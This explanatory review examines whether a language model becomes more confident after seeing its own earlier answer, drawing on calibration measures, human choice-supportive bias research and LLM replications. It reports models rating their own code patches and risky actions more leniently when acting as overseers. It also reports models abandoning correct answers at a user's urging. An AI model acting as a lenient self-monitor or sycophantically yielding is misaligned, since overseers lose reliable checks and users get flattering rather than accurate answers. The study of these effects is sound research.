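# Does seeing its own earlier answer make a language model more confident in it?

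## What the question means and how a model's confidence is measured

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and its input for each token is everything in the conversation so far, including its own earlier text. When a model receives a follow-up about an answer it gave, its input therefore includes that answer. This happens constantly, such as when a user asks "are you sure?", a programmer has a coding assistant review code it has just produced, or an agent (a model that works through many steps with tools) builds each step on the last. In each case someone relies on the model to judge its own work, and that judgement loses much of its value if simply having the answer in its input makes the model more confident.

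Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, give an example of the kind of question that makes this testable. What is the latitude of Ban Pa Sak: (a) 16.8 or (b) 25.3? In their sample exchange the model answers b. Suppose the user now asks how sure it is, as a percentage. Suppose also that the model gave b a 60% chance just before it answered, and now gives it 85%. Apart from the follow-up itself, the only new thing in the input is the letter b. No map has arrived and nobody has offered a second opinion. (The answer is wrong, as it happens. Kumaran and colleagues made each false option by moving the true latitude up or down by half, and only 16.8 yields the other number that way.)

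In their own experiment, the researchers measured confidence from the network's output instead of asking the model for a percentage. They gave the model a chance to change its answer, sometimes showing its first answer and sometimes showing "xx" in its place. In their main test model, seeing the first answer raised confidence by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### What a model has in view

Anthropic's *Context windows* defines the context window as all the text a model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself, and likens it to working memory. Beyond that text, the model has only its weights, the numbers set by training, which don't change during a conversation. By default, nothing carries over between requests, so a developer's program sends the full conversation history each time, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*. A model therefore "sees"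 its earlier answer only in the sense that the answer is among the tokens in its input. If an experimenter deletes the answer, the model has no memory of having given it. Kumaran and colleagues point out that nobody can do this with people, who remember both their choice and how sure they said they were.

Labels divide a chat into user turns, which are meant to hold what the person wrote, and assistant turns, which are meant to hold what the model wrote, but nothing enforces this. Anthropic lets developers write earlier assistant messages themselves, and Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) noted in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that language models typically have no explicit way to tell their own tokens from a third party's. An experimenter can therefore put the same answer in either turn and compare the results. Researchers call text placed in the assistant's turn, as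 if the model had written it, a prefill. Anthropic uses the word more narrowly, for an unfinished assistant message at the end of the input, which the model then continues. Its models after the Claude 4.5 generation reject this kind of prefill but still accept invented assistant messages earlier in the conversation, which are enough for most of these experiments.

For each next token, the network computes a probability for every candidate, and the program draws one, a step called sampling. At a sampling temperature of 1, it draws in proportion to the probabilities; lower temperatures favour the likelier tokens. A model that gives "a" a probability of 0.75 and "b" 0.25 will write "a" about three times in four at temperature 1. The written letter looks the same whether its probability was 0.75 or 0.99, or whether it was an unlikely option drawn by chance.

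Text in the assistant's turn may not have been written by the model. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes on-policy judgement, where a model rates something it generated, from off-policy judgement, where it rates fixed material from elsewhere, even if that material is in the assistant's turn. Much of the literature is off-policy. For example, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) puts each of the four options of a multiple-choice question into the assistant's turn, one at a time, so at most one of them is the option the model would most often have chosen.

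Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes the model trying approaches, checking intermediate results and abandoning paths that fail, and attributes better answers on hard problems to this work. But the reasoning is not always kept for the next turn. In the example conversation in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide from the GPT-5.5 period, the visible input and output carry over from step to step but the reasoning tokens do not. Anthropic also removed reasoning from earlier turns in the Claude 4.6 period. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that its newest models can use that reasoning again if the developer sends it back unchanged, but that a model that cannot read the reasoning receives the answer without it. So when a model gets a follow-up question, it may see its earlier conclusion but not the reasoning behind it, and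 this affects whether a rise in confidence is reasonable.

### Three ways to obtain a confidence figure

Token-probability confidence comes straight from the network. Before any probability there is a raw score for each token, called a logit. In a question with lettered options the experimenter takes the logits $x_i$ of the letters at the point where the answer should appear and converts them:

$$\text{confidence}_i = \frac{\exp(x_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(x_j/\tau)}$$

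$\tau$ is also a temperature, but the experimenter applies it afterwards, so it doesn't affect the sampling. Kumaran and colleagues used 40,000 latitude questions to choose the value that made confidence match accuracy as closely as possible, which was 3.3 for Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. This correction is large enough to lower a confidence of 0.97 to 0.75, so the model repeats its answers far more regularly than its corrected confidence would suggest.

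Verbal confidence is the confidence level a model writes when asked how sure it is of an answer. Researchers usually ask for a percentage. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also used a scale of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they mapped to evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. Measuring verbal confidence requires no access to the network's internals, so the method works with any commercial model.

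The third measure, P(True), comes from Kadavath and colleagues. The prompt repeats the question, gives a proposed answer, and has the model choose whether that answer is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model gives to (A). This avoids a problem with open-ended questions, where different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", split the probability between them. Kadavath and colleagues found the judgement harder when the proposed answer was the model's own sample. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated, but with examples it became reasonably reliable. They suggested that such samples may lie close to the model's own boundary between true and false, or that the model may be overconfident about them.

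Measuring P(True) requires showing the model an answer, and so does asking it afterwards for a percentage confidence in a particular answer. Only token probabilities can be measured before the answer exists. Studies that compare "answer shown" with "answer hidden" therefore rely on token probabilities, while studies that use the other two measures always show the answer and vary who appears to have written it.

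The measures also disagree with each other. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put 100 trivia questions to two models and kept 99 after checking the answer key. DeepSeek Flash got 90.9% of them right. The confidence it stated along with its answers closely matched this accuracy, but when asked in a second request for the probability that the same answer was true, it gave an average of only 77.6%. Meyer and colleagues call this second figure P(True) as well, though they had no access to token probabilities and used the number the model reported. Rewording the request for the same fixed answers moved the figure by 4 to 8 points on average. A comparison between two ways of presenting an answer is therefore reliable only to the extent that the two prompts match in every other respect.

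The figures also don't behave like probabilities. The chances of four mutually exclusive options should add up to 100%. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each option separately, the totals averaged between roughly 135% and 243%, depending on the measure, even when the option was in the user's turn.

### Calibration, and what each score can detect

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its record: of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts $N$ answers into groups $B_m$ of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

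$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

For example, a model might answer 100 questions, giving 60 answers a confidence of 0.9 and the other 40 a confidence of 0.6. If 48 of the first group (80%) and 26 of the second (65%) are right, the gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The model was overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second, but the ECE counts both gaps as positive. Keeping the signs gives an average of 0.04, which is mild overconfidence. The sign matters for a question about inflated confidence, because a higher ECE alone does not show that confidence was too high. ECE values from different papers are also only roughly comparable, because methods vary. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use ten groups of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten groups with equal numbers of answers.

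The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and a model that always reports 0.5 scores 0.25. The 100 answers above score 0.194. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of calibration. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The answers in the example have an AUROC of 0.59.

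In this example, adding 0.1 to every confidence figure without changing the answers raises the ECE from 0.08 to 0.14 and the Brier score from 0.194 to 0.212. AUROC stays at 0.59 because the ranking doesn't change. AUROC falls when confidence rises mainly for wrong answers, so that they rank among the right ones. Khullar and colleagues report a drop of this kind, from 0.99 to 0.89, in ratings of code patches that the model had written in the same response.

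### Three outcomes that can come apart

After seeing its own earlier answer, a model might report a higher confidence figure, change the answer less often, or rate its work more leniently. These effects can occur separately, and each requires a different kind of evidence, though researchers sometimes treat them as one.

In language models, choice-supportive bias means higher confidence in an answer when the model can see that it gave that answer. The term comes from research on people, who tend to judge an option more favourably because they chose it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use "ownership bias" for a related comparison, in which the answer is visible both times but appears once in the assistant's turn and once in the user's. In either case, confidence can rise from 0.6 to 0.9 without changing the model's answer.

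A model can change its answer without changing its confidence. If it always gives option A a probability of 0.75 and option B 0.25, and samples afresh each time, its second answer will differ from its first in 37.5% of cases (2 × 0.75 × 0.25). If seeing the first answer makes the model repeat it, these changes disappear, but the model may be no more confident than before. Kumaran and colleagues therefore use the condition with a hidden answer and no advice as a baseline, where any switching reflects sampling and small differences between prompts. They measure final confidence as the option's probability at the moment of the final answer, which also determines whether the model switches. The two outcomes are therefore nearly the same measurement, and a mere tendency to repeat the first answer would show up in both, which is a good reason for the separate copying control they ran.

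Lenient ratings have mostly been studied in work on oversight. Khullar and colleagues had models score a code patch or a computer action from 0 to 10 for correctness or risk, or decide whether to approve it. They define self-attribution bias as rating the same action more favourably when the conversation implies that the rater produced it. A risk score is not a probability, so calibration in the strict sense does not apply. Tests can show whether a patch works, but there is often no comparable check on how risky an action was, so the researchers have to compare ratings of the same action with and without that implication. Self-preference means that a model acting as judge scores its own text above other text of equal quality. The texts must be of equal quality because a strong model may favour its own text simply because it is better. Self-correction means that a model revises its answer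 without outside feedback.

### When a rise in confidence is rational

On the earlier two-option question, a calibrated model might assign a probability of 0.75 to option a and then sample "a" as its answer. In response to the next prompt, it estimates how likely a is to be right.

If the network can still compute the same probabilities from the same question, the answer should be 0.75. The letter on the page came out of those probabilities and a random draw, and the draw has no connection with geography. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, a theory of human confidence, describe this as the first-order case: one internal state drives both the choice and the judgement of the choice, so the choice itself is no further evidence. (Fleming is also an author of the latitude experiment.)

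Suppose instead that the model treats the "a" as the word of an independent witness who is right 75% of the time. It starts at 0.75, adds the witness, and by Bayes' rule arrives at

$$\frac{0.75^2}{0.75^2 + 0.25^2} = 0.90$$

In odds, the model has multiplied 3 to 1 by another 3 to 1. This would be correct if the second 3 to 1 came from a witness with separate information, and Kumaran and colleagues use the same rule to calculate how much a model should change its confidence when it receives advice of a given accuracy. But applying the rule to the model's own answer counts the same evidence twice. Re-reading the answer again would count it a third time and raise the model's confidence to 0.96. Even a fresh sample from the model is poor evidence: in the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, for four of DeepSeek Flash's nine wrong answers, three further attempts all gave the same wrong answer.

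Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, give a reason to expect this mistake from the way language models learn. In their example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. A model watches an expert who has been told where the prize is and always opens the right box, so it learns to infer the prize's location with certainty from the expert's choice. When the model has to choose without that information, it picks box 1 at random, processes the choice as if the expert had made it, and predicts the prize with probability 1. The correct probability is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. Their remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, which give evidence about their effects but not about the hidden facts that would have guided an expert. Human text resembles the expert's choices in that people who write down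 a latitude have often looked it up. A model trained to predict such text therefore has grounds to treat a written answer as evidence, but those grounds fail when the model sampled the answer itself. The argument shows how the error could arise, but experiments are needed to measure how far trained chat models commit it.

But a model's earlier answer is sometimes real evidence. Suppose a model reaches the answer "a" through long reasoning that gets such problems right 90% of the time, and the reasoning is then dropped from its context. When the model briefly considers the question again without seeing its answer, it gives "a" a probability of only 0.55. Seeing the answer should raise its confidence to about 0.90, because the answer reflects reasoning the model can no longer consult. Fleming and Daw reach the same conclusion for people in what they call the second-order case, where the evidence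 behind a choice differs from the evidence available when judging it later, though the two are correlated. A rational judge then uses the choice as a clue to the evidence it can't access. In one of their simulations, the later evidence is neutral but confidence is still around 0.7, because the judge knows that its choices are usually good. However, they also predict that people who rate their confidence after choosing will be less confident on average than people who rate it beforehand, and will better distinguish right choices from wrong ones.

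Most real exchanges fall somewhere between these cases. A model that reasons for several minutes loses much more when its reasoning is removed than one that answers with a single letter, although even the second model may give slightly different probabilities if the second prompt is worded differently. A rise in confidence therefore counts as inflation only when accuracy does not rise with it, for example when the answers a model gives 0.90 after seeing them are right no more often than those it would have given 0.75 with the answer hidden. By this test, the double-counting model's confidence is inflated by 15 points. The confidence of the model that lost its reasoning is not inflated, and it would have been 35 points too low had the model ignored its own answer. An underconfident model can also gain some confidence without becoming overconfident. DeepSeek Flash's confidence averaged 77.6%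 on answers that were right 90.9% of the time, so it could have risen 13 points before the model became overconfident.

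## Experiments on people who have just made a choice, and repeats of them on language models

Psychologists had studied how making a choice affects people for half a century before anyone could study the same effect in language models. Most of their experiments measure how much people like something, which has no right answer, so nobody can check whether the liking increased too much. A few instead measure confidence or perception, which is closer to the question about models. The oldest design also has a statistical flaw that can mislead experimenters as easily with models as with people.

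### Choosing and liking

Brehm (1956), in *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives*, recruited 225 female students at the University of Minnesota for what he told them was consumer research. Each student rated eight products, such as a toaster and a desk lamp, on a scale from 1 to 8. As payment, she chose one of two products that Brehm had picked based on her ratings. He boxed her choice and put it with her belongings, and she then rated all eight products again. Among students who had initially given the two products similar ratings and had read nothing new about either, the chosen product rose by an average of 0.26 points and the rejected one fell by 0.66, after a correction for the tendency of extreme ratings to drift back towards the middle. Another 30 students received a product as a gift, without choosing it, and rated it no higher afterwards.

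Brehm was testing cognitive dissonance theory, which his adviser Leon Festinger had developed. According to this theory, someone who has chosen the toaster over the lamp feels uneasy about the lamp's good points and the toaster's faults, and relieves the unease by thinking better of the toaster and worse of the lamp. Daryl Bem later proposed a rival theory, self-perception theory, in which people work out what they like partly by observing what they do. Bem's theory is easier to apply to a language model because it requires a record of the choice but no discomfort.

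For decades researchers repeated Brehm's design and found the same spread between chosen and rejected items. Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, then argued that the design would produce a spread even if choosing had no effect. Suppose 100 people each rate two art prints at 5 out of 10, but the ratings are noisy and the tie hides real differences. Half of these people like print A at 5.5 and print B at 4.5, and the other half the reverse. Everyone now picks the print they like better. When they rate the prints again and the noise averages out, the chosen prints score 5.5 and the rejected ones 4.5. Nobody's liking has changed, but a one-point gap appears because the choices separate the prints people first rated too low from those they first rated too high. The gap shrinks to 0.6 if people pick the print they like better only 80% of the time, and disappears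 if they pick at random.

Brehm made the problem worse by excluding 48 students who chose the product they had rated lower. Their first ratings were the least reliable, and the gift group still included people with similarly unreliable ratings. Brehm checked the excluded students and found that their ratings had, if anything, also moved in favour of their choice, but the artefact would produce that shift too.

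To test the argument, Chen and Risen had 80 students rank 15 art prints twice and choose between the prints they had first ranked 7th and 9th. Half chose between the two rankings, as in Brehm's design, and their chosen print gained 2.20 places on the rejected one. The other half chose after the second ranking, and their chosen print had gained 1.75 places before they chose it. The difference between the groups was not significant. In a second study, 100 students made a single choice and expected to receive the print they chose. The gain was 1.94 places for those who chose between the rankings and 0.94 for those who chose afterwards (p = 0.06), so making the choice may have caused about half of the 1.94-place gain.

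*Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (Alós-Ferrer and Shi, 2015) showed that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof is incorrect as stated, though the result holds in a particular case. This error does little to restore the older experiments as evidence, because the students who chose last still showed a spread, and *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) reported one in simulated people whose preferences never changed. The simulated spread was also larger after hard choices than after easy ones, a pattern that researchers had taken as support for dissonance theory.

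One way to avoid this problem is to make sure the choice cannot reflect any existing preference. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) had 21 people rate 80 holiday destinations and then choose between pairs of them "subliminally". The participants believed that two names would flash for two milliseconds, too briefly to read. In fact only nonsense strings appeared, and the computer revealed the two destinations after the participant had pressed left or right. The ratings of the "chosen" destinations still rose (p < 0.03), while those of the rejected ones did not change. In two further groups, of 19 and 20 people, the computer openly made the choice, and neither rating changed.

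The statistical evidence is weak, since the rise for chosen places was not clearly larger than the change for rejected ones (p < 0.1). But the design separates the effect of choosing from everything the chooser knew beforehand. It is also the closest human parallel to a model that draws a letter at random and then reads it back. The participants thought a meaningless button press expressed their own taste, and given that belief, it made sense to raise their ratings. Sharot and colleagues point out that self-perception theory would explain the result this way.

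Izuma and Murayama combined four studies that avoided the artefact and found a difference of 0.26 standard deviations, against 0.61 in an earlier analysis of the traditional design. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 such studies of 2,191 people in total. They estimated the effect at 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and found no evidence that unpublished failures explained it. By contrast, *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021), a large pre-registered online experiment with real incentives, found no effect of mere choice on decisions under risk. Choosing probably changes how much people like the options, but by less than the older literature implied and perhaps not when the options are gambles.

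The same problem applies to models. An experimenter who finds that a model is more confident in the answers it chose than in those it rejected has learned almost nothing about whether seeing its choice raised its confidence, since the model chose those answers because it already gave them a higher probability. The experiment has to compare the model's confidence in the same answer when it can see that it chose that answer and when it can't.

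### Choosing and believing

Robert Knox and James Inkster (1968) measured something closer to confidence. In *Postdecision Dissonance at Post Time*, they asked people at a racetrack to rate their horse's chance of winning on a scale from 1 to 7. The median rating was 3.48, roughly a "fair" chance, among the 69 people asked just before placing a two-dollar bet, and 4.81, nearer to a "good" chance, among the 72 asked just after. Placing a bet doesn't change the horse's chance of winning, so confidence appears to have risen without any new evidence.

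The comparison has two weaknesses as a guide to models. First, both groups had already picked a horse, so the gap between them reflects the effect of committing money, and a chat model commits nothing when it names an option. Second, the groups were made up of different people, so anyone who switched at the window to a horse they trusted more would raise the average confidence measured after the bet. This is a form of the problem Chen and Risen identified.

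Choices can also distort what people remember. In *Misremembrance of Options Past* (2000), Mara Mather, Eldar Shafir and Marcia Johnson had people choose between options such as two job candidates, each described by good and bad features. Later the participants saw the features again, mixed with new ones, and had to say which option each had belonged to or whether it was new. They tended to attribute good features to the option they had chosen and bad ones to the option they had rejected. The term "choice-supportive" originally described this kind of error in remembering facts the person had read.

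In *Memory Attributions for Choices*, Linda Henkel and Mather (2007) then tested whether the bias depends on what people chose or on what they believe they chose. They misled some participants about which option they had picked. The participants' memories favoured the option they now believed they had chosen, even when they had rejected it. Johansson and colleagues (2013) found a similar effect on liking. People misled into thinking they had chosen a face they had turned down later rated that face higher and chose it more often. An original preference for the option cannot explain either result, because people had first preferred the other one.

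The same effect appears in judgements that take only seconds and don't involve likes or dislikes. In Mehrdad Jazayeri and Anthony Movshon's *A New Perceptual Illusion Reveals Mechanisms of Sensory Decoding* (2007), people watched a cloud of moving dots and judged whether it was drifting clockwise or anticlockwise of a reference mark. On some trials they then indicated the exact direction. Their estimates were shifted away from the mark, towards the side they had just chosen, and the error was larger when the motion was weak or its direction was close to the mark.

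Alan Stocker and Eero Simoncelli (2007) explained this with a self-consistency model in *A Bayesian Model of Conditioned Perception*. Let $m$ be the noisy impression of the motion, $\theta$ its true direction and $H$ the side of the mark it falls on. A rational observer keeps both sides in play and weights each by its probability:

$$p(\theta \mid m) = \sum_{H} p(\theta \mid m, H)\,p(H \mid m)$$

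The self-consistent observer replaces this with $p(\theta \mid m, \hat{H})$, where $\hat{H}$ is the side already named, and so treats an uncertain judgement as settled. Suppose the impression is 1° clockwise of the mark, the noise has a standard deviation of 4°, and all directions were equally likely beforehand. The chance that the motion was clockwise is only 60%, and the best estimate is 1°. An observer who has said "clockwise" and rules out the 40% chance that it was anticlockwise will estimate about 3.6°. Estimates made this way never contradict the judgement, but they are less accurate on average.

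Researchers disagree about whether people really do this. Jazayeri and Movshon thought that the brain gives more weight to neurons that respond to directions further from the mark, because this helps it compare the motion with the mark, and then uses the same weighting for the estimate. On this view, the judgement itself does not distort the estimate. Elisa Zamboni and colleagues (2016) found that the error disappeared when they removed the reference line before the estimate, although the participants had already made their judgement. This counts against a simple version of the self-consistency model. The self-consistency model is still useful here, because a language model that took its earlier answer as given would make the mistake it describes.

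In Fleming and Daw's second-order account, a person's own action has a more modest role, as an imperfect clue to the evidence behind it. Let $d$ be the correct answer, $a$ the person's action, $X_{\text{act}}$ the internal evidence that drove the action and $X_{\text{conf}}$ the evidence available when the person judges it. Confidence is then

$$P(d=a \mid X_{\text{conf}}, a) = \frac{P(a \mid X_{\text{conf}}, d=a)\,P(d=a \mid X_{\text{conf}})}{\sum_{d'} P(a \mid X_{\text{conf}}, d')\,P(d' \mid X_{\text{conf}})}$$

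The right-hand factor in the numerator is what the person would believe from the later evidence alone. The left-hand factor is how likely the person would have been to act this way if the action were correct. $X_{\text{act}}$ doesn't appear in the formula because the person can no longer consult it, but it determines how informative the action is.

Suppose someone is right 84% of the time, their two sources of evidence are equally noisy, and their later evidence is neutral. If the two sources are independent, the action should count in full and confidence should be 0.84. If the sources have a correlation of 0.6, confidence should be 0.69. As the correlation approaches 1, confidence should fall toward 0.5, because the action only repeats evidence the person can still see. A judge who ignored the correlation would say 0.84 every time and be overconfident in all but the first case.

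The racetrack bettors were more confident after betting, the opposite of what Fleming and Daw's theory predicts. That theory concerns quick decisions that are right or wrong, so this result doesn't refute it. But the bettors' added confidence is hard to explain as a rational use of their own action as evidence, and something like dissonance or commitment fits it better.

### When people cannot remember choosing

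Amnesia is the nearest human equivalent to hiding a model's earlier answer from it. *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?* (Matthew Lieberman, Kevin Ochsner and colleagues, 2001) reports the results of giving Brehm's task to patients who form few lasting memories of recent events. The patients ranked art prints, chose between some of them and ranked them again. The gap between chosen and rejected prints widened as much as it did in people with normal memory. For years psychologists cited this as evidence that a choice can change people's preferences even if they don't consciously remember making it.

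Chen and Risen's argument undermines that conclusion. Izuma and Murayama point out that students who choose after the second ranking also show a spread, even though they cannot remember a choice they have not yet made. The artefact could explain all of the patients' results.

Mariam Chammat, Imen El Karoui and colleagues (2017) studied the question again in *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Depends on Episodic Memory*, using a design that controls for this problem. People with normal memory changed their preferences only for items they correctly remembered choosing or rejecting. Amnesic patients' preferences did not change for items they had forgotten. The evidence from patients is limited, and people may remember best the choices they cared about most, which could explain part of the result in the healthy group. Still, on present evidence, a person needs to remember a choice for it to change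 their preferences.

Together with the experiments that misled people about their choices, this suggests that the effect depends on people believing they chose something. It seems to vanish when they don't remember the choice, and it appears for an option they never chose when they falsely remember choosing it. If models resemble people in this respect, deleting the earlier answer from the input should remove any bias, and inserting an answer the model never gave should produce it.

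### The same designs on language models

Because a model's "memory" of a choice is text in its input, the human experiments measure something different when researchers repeat them on models.

In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang, Cao and colleagues (2025) began with Henkel and Mather's memory task. They had 17 models choose between pairs of options with ten features each, such as "very comfortable seats" or an "unidentified rattling sound". Later in the same conversation, the models said which option each feature belonged to, or whether it was new. Most models assigned good features more accurately when those features belonged to the option they had chosen. Smaller models tended to show more bias than larger ones of the same family, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant bias.

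OpenAI's GPT models were also more likely to assign bad features to the option they had chosen, which makes that option look worse. A model that connects every feature with the option it has mentioned most recently, or most often, could behave like this without preferring its own choice. Since the right answers were in the input, the errors are failures to read the text correctly, and Zhuang and colleagues call them contextual hallucinations. They provide little evidence about what a model would do if it made no such mistakes.

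For that reason the researchers added a task that does not depend on memory. A model chose between two candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral traits in random combinations. An evaluating model then received the result and described both candidates' neutral traits. GPT-4o scored how favourable each description was, from -5 to 5. Across 50 runs per model, all 19 models described the rejected candidate's neutral traits negatively, and most described the winner's neutrally or positively. The 284 people who did a matching task showed a clear bias of the same kind, averaging 2.11 for the candidate they had chosen and -2.17 for the one they had rejected. Many of the models were less biased than the people.

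This comparison is open to Chen and Risen's objection. A model may choose a candidate because it finds her good traits more impressive, and that impression may also affect how it rates her neutral traits, even if no choice is made. Zhuang and colleagues ran a better test by changing "was chosen" to "was chosen by you". The average score rose from 2.30 to 3.50 for the chosen candidate and fell from -1.6 to -2.3 for the rejected one, so the gap grew from 3.9 points to 5.8, although both conditions used the same kind of traits. This suggests that telling the model it made the choice affects its ratings. But the reported statistical tests compare the chosen and rejected candidates under each wording, and do not directly test whether the gap grew.

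The best-known of these repeats, *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025), concerns attitudes. It used a design called induced compliance, in which people write an essay and then report their own views on its subject. According to dissonance theory, people shift towards what they have written, and more so if they feel that they wrote it freely. GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one on a neutral subject. It then rated Putin on four questions, with instructions to set the essay aside and answer from its broad knowledge.

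In the first study, with 150 runs, the ratings moved strongly in the direction of the essay. The researchers acknowledged that this could be a simple "context window" effect, in which positive text in the input makes further positive text more likely. They expected such an effect to be the same whether or not GPT-4o had a choice of essay, so they varied choice in a second study of 900 runs. Some prompts demanded a particular essay. Others told GPT-4o that it could choose freely, but that the experimenters already had plenty of one kind and would find the other more useful. Ratings after the positive and negative essays differed by 1.76 standard deviations when GPT-4o had no choice and by 2.32 when it supposedly had one. Differences in essay quality, as scored by Claude 3.5, did not account for the gap.

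About three quarters of the shift therefore appeared without any choice, and could come from the essay's text alone. Lehr and colleagues describe the remaining quarter as a functional analogue of human selfhood. In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* (2025), Cummins and colleagues objected that seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt can change a model's answers in extreme and unintuitive ways, and that no analogue of a self is needed to explain this. In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues said they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, and offered new data against the context window explanation.

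*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated the essay experiment with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. People who wrote an essay against their own view changed their attitudes more than people who wrote a neutral one, but whether they had a choice made no significant difference. GPT-4o thus shows the textbook effect of choice more clearly than people do. This may be because its training text contained many descriptions of it, though nobody has tested this.

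The GPT-4o study is at most suggestive about confidence. It shows that a few words about free choice can increase a text's influence on later ratings. But the prompts for the two conditions differ in more than what they imply about who decided, and neither study gave GPT-4o the same essay as someone else's work. The ratings also have no correct value, so it is impossible to tell which were distorted.

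The most recent repeat instead tests whether people and models notice when someone misreports their choice. In the original experiments on "choice blindness", people picked the more attractive of two faces, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, and participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Many then explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) applied this method to the kind of comparison that companies use to train chat models, in which a person reads two AI responses and picks the better one.

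Wu's 50 participants each judged 20 pairs. On four of them, the next page displayed the rejected response under a heading that said the participant had selected it, and asked for a justification. Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. In 21% of cases, their justification drew on the content of the response they had turned down. In another 34.5% it still described the response they had really chosen, which suggests that some memory of the choice survived even though they raised no objection. (Language models did the initial sorting of these justifications, and Wu checked the results.)

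Wu then had 15 models choose between responses and told each, in a friendly tone, that it had preferred the other one. Nine models almost always corrected the false claim, accepting it in at most 1.5% of cases. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33% of cases. In a variant, the models at first gave only the letter of their choice, without reasons. Acceptance rose significantly in four models, with the largest rise in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still noticed nearly every error, and one did better without its reasons in view.

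Wu takes this as evidence that some models detect the error by matching it against their earlier text instead of monitoring themselves. But a model could only know what it had answered by matching text or working out the answer again, and the letter was in the input even in the variant. A model that accepts a false report of its choice may have misread the conversation or may be agreeing with the user. The results can't separate the two, but another of Wu's conditions suggests that models have a strong tendency to agree. When the user reported the choice correctly, said that the other response was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the median model switched in 91.4% of cases.

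A model can therefore see its earlier answer and the reasons for it, and still abandon that answer at a user's suggestion. This is evidence against the idea that seeing an answer makes models keep it whatever happens next. It doesn't show whether they become more confident before the user objects, because Wu didn't record confidence. In all three repeats, the model's choice or essay, or a statement of what it had chosen, stayed in the input, so none of them included the equivalent of amnesia that Kumaran and colleagues created by hiding the answer.

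## Experiments that show or hide the model's own answer

Hiding a model's earlier answer from it is the most direct way to test whether seeing that answer raises its confidence. Kumaran and colleagues ran this test on five models in their 2025 preprint, along with three control experiments. The journal version, *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. It covers six models, according to Huang and Zhang's *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), but the numbers below come from the preprint.

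### One trial

A trial starts with a question such as the one about Ban Pa Sak. The model writes "My answer is b", and the experimenters record its confidence. They then build a second prompt from the original question, a model turn and a new user message. The model turn contains the answer in the shown condition and "xx" in the hidden condition, where the user message also explains the replacement.

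The user message also describes a second language model, supposedly trained on exactly the same dataset, and states its accuracy, such as 70%. The experimenters invented this adviser and its answers, and set its accuracy from 50% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The adviser picks the other option, picks the same option, or gives neutral advice, with its answer also replaced by "xx". The message ends by telling the model that it may change its answer and asking for a final choice. Final confidence is the probability of the letter the model chose first, even if it now writes the other one.

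Two displays, three kinds of advice and six levels of accuracy make 36 versions of each question. Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions in every version. The other models answered 500, except for o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, which answered 150 because of the cost.

### Fewer changes of answer and higher confidence

Averaged over the three kinds of advice, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when the answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the answer was visible, the model changed it in 39.2% of trials with opposing advice and in none of the 24,000 trials with agreeing or neutral advice. When the answer was hidden, the model changed it in 85.0% of trials with opposing advice and almost never with agreeing advice, which implies a rate of roughly 12% with neutral advice. So when the model received no advice either way, it changed its answer in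 about 12% of trials with the answer hidden and in none with it visible.

To judge whether the average rise of 0.21 from seeing the answer was too large, Kumaran and colleagues compared the model's final confidence with that of an ideal observer, who applies Bayes' rule to the model's first-turn confidence and the advice. Their score is the model's final confidence minus the observer's, averaged across questions, so a positive score means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. Neutral advice contains no information, so the observer's confidence stays the same and the score equals the model's average change in confidence since the first turn. With neutral advice, the score was 0.001 when the answer was hidden and 0.210 when it was shown.

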